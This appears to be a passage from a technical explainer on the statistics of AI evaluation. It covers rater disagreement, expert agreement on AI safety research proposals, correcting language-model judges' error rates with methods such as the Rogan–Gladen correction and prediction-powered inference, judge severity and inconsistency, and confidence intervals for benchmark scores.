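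The modelled opinions also depend on the strong assumption that β is the same for every item in a task. With a β of 27%, the formula would imply that 27% of raters find it reasonable to call "Have a nice day" toxic, even if everyone picked No. A real study would probably find a β near zero for that greeting and a much higher one for the Cheesehead sentence. The experiments show how badly forced-choice agreement can mislead under a range of assumptions, but they do not measure how often people accept two answers.

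### What to collect

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, depending on what the evaluator can still change.

| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can specify the task fully | Tell raters what to do when several answers are reasonable, for example with a defined Maybe or Tie option |
| Full specification is impossible | Collect response sets and compare the shares of raters and judge runs that accept each option |
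| Forced-choice ratings already exist | Collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and use them to estimate β |
| Only forced-choice ratings are available | Compare the full distributions of answers, not just the majority answers |

One suggested metric for response sets is the mean squared error. On the example item, people accept Yes and No at rates of 60% and 70%, while Judge X accepts them at 45% and 55%. Judge X's squared error is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, and Judge Y's is zero. The evaluator averages these errors over all items.

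When only forced-choice ratings exist, the best measure was often the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution h to the judge's distribution j:

KL(h, j) = sum over options of h × log(h / j)

This measure heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people chose. If 45% of people pick Yes and the judge picks it 1% of the time, the divergence is about 1.39 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.005 for a judge that splits evenly. Swapping h and j gives a different measure, which did worse in the experiments. The unswapped measure still cannot detect the problem with Judge X, whose divergence on the example item is zero. In the earlier version of the study, judges selected with the unswapped measure were nearly as good as those selected with response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

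When only 100 paired ratings were used to estimate how people choose, the judges selected by mean squared error were almost as good as those selected with complete information. Following the third recommendation would then require few paired ratings, but these pairs came from the same modelled raters, so the experiment could not test whether 100 are enough when β differs between items. An estimate from 100 pairs would also be imprecise. If 55 of 100 real raters picked No and 15 of those 55 also accepted Yes, the 95% confidence interval for β would run from about 17% to 40%. An evaluator should spread the pairs over clear and divided items and check whether β differs between them.

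Response sets may take raters more effort and therefore cost more per item. Some raters might also mark every option to avoid thinking about a hard case. Including a few items with only one defensible answer would reveal this. The method requires a fixed list of options, so it does not directly apply to a judge that rates factuality on a continuous scale from 1 to 100. Once the evaluator has a sound set of human ratings, they can use estimates of a judge's error rates to correct its scores on the remaining items.

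### When experts disagree

Hiring experts can prevent some mistakes, but experts also disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether language models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

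Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was 59% for confident scores before discussion. For revised scores given with strong confidence, agreement with researchers from the other discussion pair was 68%, but this comparison includes only 65 cases, too few to establish how much the discussions helped. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%.

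Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems. In another 23%, researchers had different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Dawid and Skene's model would treat all of these as errors, but two researchers can weigh importance against feasibility differently without either being wrong.

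To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each with that researcher's preference as its gold label. Other researchers' scores could be compared with the gold label on 85 of these pairs, and agreed with it 77% of the time. The filter makes the labels more dependable, but it also removes the close decisions that a research manager may most need help with. A high score would show that a model recognises large differences in quality, but would be weaker evidence of how well it judges close calls.

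The limited agreement also lowers the score that a perfect model could get. Suppose each researcher gives the answer that most experts would give with probability a, and their departures from it are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives an a of about 0.87. A model that always gave the majority answer would match only 87% of the gold labels. It could still score above the human figure of 77%, which compares one fallible rating with another. As with wrong answer keys, the label errors also narrow the gaps between models' scores, here by about a quarter. If the filter made the gold labels more accurate than the ratings used to check them, as seems likely, the highest possible score would be above 87%.

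Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would also score around 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real ability. No other model they tested improved in both formats.

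The models struggled partly because they interpreted the task differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked both groups not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged the proposals on that basis anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. This is consistent with the schedule, which gave researchers 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them. More time would probably prevent some misreadings and let researchers look up earlier work. It might do less to resolve disagreements about which research matters most. When researchers disagree about a pair of proposals for that reason, the evaluator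 could record the disagreement instead of choosing one researcher's preference as the gold label.

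## Using a language model as judge and correcting its errors

An evaluator can check a language model judge by comparing its ratings with people's ratings of a random sample of the same replies. Suppose a judge rates 10,200 chatbot replies as toxic or harmless. The evaluator picks 200 of them at random, and people rate these without seeing the judge's ratings.

| | People say toxic | People say harmless | Total |
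|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says toxic | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Judge says harmless | 1 | 178 | 179 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of toxic replies that the judge flags, here 11 of 12, or about 92%. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless replies that it passes, here 178 of 188, or about 95%. Both measures assume that the human ratings are correct, so any problems with those ratings on items that have more than one defensible answer also affect Se and Sp.

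The judge agrees with people on 94.5% of the sample, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 94%. The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The judge missed one toxic reply and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, so it makes the chatbot look more toxic than it is.

The sample that people check has to be random. A company might have people check only the replies that the judge flagged, because those include most of the toxic ones. The judge would then appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, since it flagged every reply in the sample.

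### Correcting the rate

The share of replies that a judge flags follows the same formula as the pass rate under faulty coding tests. With r as the true share of toxic replies, it is

p = Se × r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and flags 10% of replies as toxic. The corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. In 10,000 replies, about 588 would be toxic, and the judge would catch 529 of them. It would also flag 471 of the 9,412 harmless replies, for a total of 1,000 flagged replies.

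The judge's errors can also make a rate look too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias changes direction when the true rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is one third for this judge. If more than a third of replies were toxic, the toxic replies it missed would outnumber the harmless ones it flagged.

When toxicity is rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. If specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall from 5.9% to 3.6%, and if it were 97%, the rate would rise to 8.0%. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% would only raise the rate from 5.9% to 6.7%.

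### How uncertain the corrected rate is

An evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

Var(r) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge rated, m₀ the number that people labelled harmless, and m₁ the number that they labelled toxic. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 188 and m₁ = 12, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2% to 9.6%. Having the judge rate more replies would hardly reduce the standard error, because uncertainty about specificity accounts for 86% of the variance.

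An evaluator who can choose how many replies of each type to label can reduce this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, the best division of 200 labels is about 184 harmless replies and 16 toxic ones, close to what a random sample provides. With 100 of each, the standard error would be 2.4 points.

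Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge had caught all 12 toxic replies, its estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and the formula would assign no uncertainty to that estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts when they calculate the interval, which would make the sensitivity 13/14, or 93%.

The correction becomes unstable as Se + Sp approaches 1. At exactly 1, the judge flags toxic and harmless replies equally often, so its ratings contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five. The corrected rate can even be negative. If the judge had flagged only 4% of replies, the formula would give −1.2%, which probably means the specificity estimate is too low or the sample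 was unlucky.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it rates 30% of the items positive. The corrected rate is then exactly zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which narrows it. If the same judge rated half the items positive, 200 labels divided equally would produce an interval about 21 points wide.

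### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's average error directly. It has three steps:

1. The judge rates every reply.
2. People label a random subset.
3. The evaluator takes the average difference between the human and judge ratings in the subset, and adds it to the judge's average for the remaining replies.

In symbols, with s for a human rating and j for a judge rating, both coded as 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless:

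estimate = average of j over the unlabelled replies + average of (s − j) over the labelled replies

In the example, the judge flags 10% of the 10,000 unlabelled replies. In the labelled sample, people find 6% toxic and the judge flags 10.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. Subtracting 4.5 points from 10% gives an estimate of 5.5%. This is lower than the 6% people found because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the unlabelled replies, which suggests that the sample was a little more toxic than average.

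If the judge's ratings are poor, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. Later versions therefore take a weighted average of the two. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight on the prediction-powered estimate that minimises the variance:

λ = Cov(s, j) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(j)]

Here n is the number of labelled replies and N the number of unlabelled ones. With this weight, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.51. The table compares the methods when the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is 5.9%, and 200 randomly chosen replies have human labels while another 10,000 do not.

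| Method | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.7 points | None |
| Rate correction | 1.9 points | Close to none |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points | None |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 1.2 points | Close to none |

The rate correction does worse here than ignoring the judge because it uses the labels only to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and disregards the share of labelled replies that were toxic. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the rate correction in large samples.

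The rate correction has an advantage when the labelled replies are not a random sample of the ones being evaluated. Suppose the company reuses an old labelled set in which half the replies are toxic. The judge would flag 47.5% of that set, so its average error there is −2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would add 2.5 points to the observed 10% and give an estimate of 12.5%, more than twice the true rate. The rate correction would still give 5.9%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common toxicity is. Lee and colleagues prefer the rate correction for this reason.

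This argument assumes that the judge handles the old and new replies equally well. If users have since adopted subtler insults, its sensitivity may have fallen, and the old figure would give the wrong correction. Estimating error rates separately for different types of reply is a partial solution. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a method that builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into a maximum likelihood estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

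### Why a judge saves at most half the labels on strong models

With the best weight, 200 labels in the example are worth about 350 without a judge. Having the judge rate millions more replies would raise this only to 360. Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain depends on the correlation ρ between human and judge ratings. No unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than a factor of

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

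They then prove that τ cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. The exact condition is that the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. The proof assumes right-or-wrong scores, labels on a random sample, and methods that treat the judge as a black box.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones correctly. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects 9 of the 10 incorrect ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. τ is only 1.64, which means that an evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs about 610 with it. If the same judge graded a model that was right half the time, τ would be 2.8.

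Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, where one model's answers served as the answer key for another, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between chatbot replies. The possible gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often much lower, particularly on MMLU. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the gain was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

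The models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. It does assume that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make the labels as useful as up to four times as many. Such a judge is plausible when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Labelling a carefully chosen sample instead of a random one could also beat the limit. However, in Dorner and colleagues' tests, one such method, which samples separately from groups of items, rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for leading models.

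### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Suppose two chatbots each give toxic replies 10% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 95% for chatbot A but 90% for chatbot B, perhaps because B often quotes insults to explain them.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Toxic replies flagged | 9% | 9% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 4.5% | 9% |
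| Observed rate | 13.5% | 18% |
| Judge's accuracy | 94.5% | 90% |

The judge classifies 92% of all replies correctly, yet chatbot B appears a third more toxic than chatbot A. Correcting both scores with the average specificity of 92.5% makes this worse. The estimates become 7.3% for A and 12.7% for B, so the gap grows from 4.5 to 5.5 points. The evaluator needs separate error rates for each chatbot.

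When a judge has the same error rates for both systems, the measured gap between them narrows, much as it does with wrong answer keys. If specificity were 95% for both chatbots and B's true rate were 20%, the measured gap would be 8.5 points instead of the true 10, but the chatbots would rank in the same order.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of a can bias a model's score by as much as 1 − a in either direction. With 95% agreement, each score could be off by up to 5 points, so an evaluator could only be sure of the order of two models whose true scores differ by more than 10 points.

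A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. A scores 95%, because it matches the key on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both it and the judge get wrong. B scores only 85%, although it is the better model. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal on MMLU with GPT-4's answers as the key and a set of artificially improved versions of Claude Sonnet. When Llama 3 70B graded ten real models, it jumbled the ranking but did not fully reverse it.

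Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examines the same problem in comparisons between prompts. If α is the false-positive rate, β the false-negative rate and r the true rate, the scorer's bias in one condition is

b = α(1 − r) − βr

The error in a comparison is the difference between the two biases. Chatbots A and B above have biases of 3.5 and 8 points, which explains the false gap of 4.5 points.

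Crayton asked six models 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer, which used fixed rules and a language model for unclear cases, marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 when compared with the judgments of another language model, Mistral Large 3. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged responses that are correctly flagged. The false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another, but these rates come from only 38 and 21 responses that Mistral judged to contain no unsupported claim, and the differences across all six conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

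The stronger evidence comes from 300 model-question pairs, for which Crayton had the reference model rate the responses in each condition compared. A neutral follow-up asked the model to reconsider. A "certainty" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and a "confidence" prompt also insisted that the subject existed and asked for an answer without hedging. An "assume" prompt told the model to assume the subject existed and to answer directly.

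| Difference in unsupported claims | Automatic scorer | Reference | 95% interval for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points | −3.2 to +7.8 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points | +2.1 to +11.8 |
| Confidence minus assume | −16.3 points | −16.7 points | −22.3 to −11.1 |

A researcher relying on the automatic scorer would have reported that the certainty prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points, but the reference ratings do not establish any increase. The scorer got the direction of the other two comparisons right. In the last one, however, a model told to assume a film exists is following instructions when it describes the film. The scores under the two prompts therefore do not measure the same thing, and correcting scoring errors cannot fix that.

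Crayton also tried the rate correction on the second comparison, with separate error rates for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7 because each condition had only 48 labelled responses. Rating the same cases under both prompts was far more informative. But the reference labels came from a language model, and a second model's labels differed from them 4.75% of the time. Changing 7 of the 600 labels in the first comparison would erase the remaining 2.3-point difference, so human ratings could change that result again.

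The scorer's measured performance also depended on the sample. Its F1 score was only 0.669 on 550 responses that Crayton selected to include many difficult cases.

### Strict judges and new versions

Judges that give marks on a scale can be consistently too strict or too lenient, a tendency that exam-marking researchers call severity. The correlation between judge and human marks does not show this, because subtracting 100 points from every mark the judge gives would leave it unchanged.

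In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured judges' severity in an audit with hypotheses fixed before data collection. Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and all but one also marked 1,400 English essays. Each judge marked each essay at least three times. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet all twelve judges' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56.

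Little is known about the people who marked the Portuguese essays, so the language model judges' distance from the human average is less certain than the 219-point spread among the judges. Two trained people marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, compared with a spread of 15% to 33% among the language models. Sunkavalli's wording of the marking guide partly determined which judges were strictest on the English essays.

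New versions of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than old ones. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average marks shifted in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would see a large drop in marks even if its students wrote just as well. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. A simple precaution is to have each new version mark the same set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%, while the smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100.

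An evaluator can correct for a judge's severity by comparing its marks with human marks on some essays and adding the average difference to its other marks. With 100 such essays, this reduced the typical error, averaged over the judges, from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human marks on individual essays. For one strict judge and a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but it also caused 16% to be wrongly passed. Some judges were also too strict with good essays and too lenient with weak ones, which adding the same number to every mark cannot fix.

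The audit did not show that severity affects which judge agrees best with people. Correcting for severity changed some positions in the ranking of judges, but by no more than chance would produce. The test could have detected only large changes.

Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression of an essay influences the separate marks for qualities such as grammar and argument. When language models and trained people marked the same English essays under the same scheme, the models showed less of it than the people did. On one set of essays, the typical model judge had a halo score of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. The planned analysis had suggested that the models showed at least as much halo effect as people, but it compared the models' marks on Portuguese essays with human marks on English ones, under different marking schemes. Sunkavalli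 considers the question open. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect in the six cheapest judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge may also give different ratings to the same item on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha:

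α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like the kappa in the review of benchmark articles, alpha corrects for chance agreement. Many researchers treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

| Judge | Are summaries factually consistent? | Which chatbot reply is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
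| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised each judge's accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 points. Turning off random sampling made the output repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average single run with sampling.

Sunkavalli's judges were more consistent, and one or two runs were enough for a dependable essay mark. But repetition did not remove their severity.

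Repeatable output can also hide sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges that each choose reply A half the time. One chooses at random on every call. The other always chooses A with half of the prompt wordings and B with the rest, so it would look stable if a single prompt were repeated.

Feng and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6 27B from 1 to 0 made its verdicts more repeatable but more dependent on the wording of the prompt. They used 40 items, 48 prompt wordings and both orders of the replies. The chance that two identical calls would give different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%, while their measure of dependence on wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. An evaluator who tests a judge at temperature zero should therefore try different wordings of the prompt as well as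 repeat it.

### What a reliability coefficient can show about a judge

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of an item from the effect of the prompt. The probability that a judge gives item j at least rating k under prompt version v is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_v(θ_j − b_vk)))

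Here θ is the item's hidden quality, a is how sharply the ratings respond to quality under that prompt, and b is the quality at which the judge is as likely as not to give rating k or higher. Choi and colleagues made three altered versions of each prompt by adding typing errors, adding line breaks or replacing some words with synonyms. They then calculated two figures for each judge and task:

- Prompt consistency is based on how widely the hidden qualities vary among items with the same rating. It measures how much this spread changes between prompt versions, and the limit is 0.10.
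- Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error. The minimum is 0.7.

None of the seven judges passed on every task. GPT-4o did well at judging the relevance of summaries, with 0.05 and 0.92, but all seven failed the reliability test on whether dialogue replies were understandable, with values between 0.34 and 0.53. Judges of images were especially sensitive to small changes in the prompt. More detailed instructions often helped, and with added step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's figure for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.01. But detailed instructions made Llama 4 Scout less consistent on the same task, so evaluators have to test them on the judge they are using.

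Choi and colleagues also compared the judges' quality estimates with human ratings. On text, the estimates tended to rise with the human ratings, though on a different scale. On images, the estimates sometimes levelled off or fell as the human ratings rose, and the correlations were close to zero. These judges had high marginal reliability (0.80 to 0.96), so they were consistently measuring something other than what people rated.

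Low marginal reliability is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues take a value below 0.7 to mean that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu (2026) objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that the value also depends on how much the items differ in true quality. If a judge's errors have a variance of 1, its reliability is 0.8 when the items' true quality has a variance of 4, but only 0.5 when that variance is 1. The low values for understandability might therefore mean only that nearly all the replies were easy to understand.

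Zhu demonstrates the problem with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes/no marks ranks the answers. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each including some of the items on a ten-item checklist, so the correct marks were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them, and 180 of its responses were usable. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so treating it as a measure of the judge's reliability would make a perfect marker look equally unreliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed.

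Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct marks as well, and reporting the judge's two error rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer (a specificity of 89.6%) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present (a sensitivity of 99.9%). Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a good first step in improving the judge.

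## Estimating how much of a score is noise

A model that answers 320 of 400 questions correctly scores 80%. The usual standard error for such a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02

so the 95% interval runs from 76% to 84%. This interval is too wide if the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on those 400 questions. More often it is too narrow, because the formula ignores other choices that the evaluator could have made differently, such as the wording of the prompt or the judge.

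### These questions, or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities an evaluation can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions the benchmark represents.

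The two need different standard errors. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let b be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and w the average variance between runs on one question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a score from n questions with K runs each, treating the questions as a random sample:

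variance for generalized accuracy = b/n + w/(nK)

If the questions are fixed, their difficulty is no longer a source of error, and the first term drops out:

variance for benchmark accuracy = w/(nK)

If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b is 1/12 and w is 1/6, and 400 questions give the following standard errors.

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
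|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

With one run per question, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. With four runs, an evaluator should average the runs for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 400 averages. Treating the 1,600 answers as independent would give 1.25 points, which is too small for generalized accuracy and still too large for benchmark accuracy.

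The choice of estimand can change a conclusion. NIST, which tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also used generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that here estimate each question's difficulty. These regressions gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but rest on more assumptions about the data. They also show where the variance comes from. One set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more between table questions. Repeating runs would therefore reduce noise more on the logic task, and adding questions would reduce it more on the table task.

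Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature. In the example above, suppose the questions are true or false and the model now always gives its more probable answer. It gets each question right every time or never, so w falls to zero but b rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.5 points, and further runs can't reduce it. If the model answers with a single letter or word, a better method is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

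### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, and a comparison of their scores can use this overlap. Suppose models A and B both take the 400-question test.

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 284 | 36 | 320 |
| A wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 304 | 96 | 400 |

Model A leads model B by 4 points. An evaluator who knows only the two scores and their standard errors would combine the errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives 2.9 points and an interval for the lead from −1.7 to 9.7. With the answers to each question, the evaluator can instead subtract B's score from A's on every question and take the standard error of the mean difference. This standard error is 1.9 points, so the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6 and excludes zero.

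Miller writes the paired standard error as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, here about 0.6. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by exactly r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example says a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Evaluators can use the same calculation to decide how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 7.8 × V/d² questions, where V is the variance of the differences. In the example V is 0.14, so detecting a 4-point gap takes about 680 questions and a 2-point gap about 2,700. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes this kind of calculation and can simulate models that tend to get the same questions wrong.

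### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is drawn independently, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or reuse one problem with different numbers. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.62 points instead of 0.86.

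If each group has m questions and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each grade-school math problem from a template. For one small model, ρ was about 0.74. With 10 versions of each of 10 templates, the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, so the 100 problems give a score only about as precise as 13 independent problems would. In repeated draws, scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with 10 templates and 2.7 points with 100. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the right value only about half the time.

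The measured increase was larger than 2.8 because draws with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates. Such draws resemble each other, so their scores vary less than the formula assumes. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the median measured ratio was 3.52. The same correction reduces the error to zero when a draw includes every item in a fixed pool.

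An evaluator with only a few groups can't estimate the clustering from the test itself. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 repositories. When all 40 tasks in a test came from a single repository, intervals based on resampling whole repositories never contained the right value, because there was only one to resample. Estimating ρ from other systems' published results fixed this, and three earlier systems were nearly as useful as ten. The method worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic with 10 templates, the widened intervals for that score contained the right value only 76% of the time.

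### Fewer than a few hundred questions

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. The interval fails most visibly on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. If it gets 18 right, the interval runs from 77% to 103%.

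Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two alternatives. The first is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for a model's accuracy is 84% to 100% after a perfect score on 20 questions, and 70% to 97% after 18 correct answers. A Bayesian interval can be calculated by first treating every accuracy as equally likely. After S correct and F wrong answers, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%. For the perfect score, this interval also starts at 84%.

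Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the questions (the bootstrap) also did poorly. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every test size. The main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian methods assumed, which gave those methods some advantage. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian methods still generally did at least as well as the normal interval.

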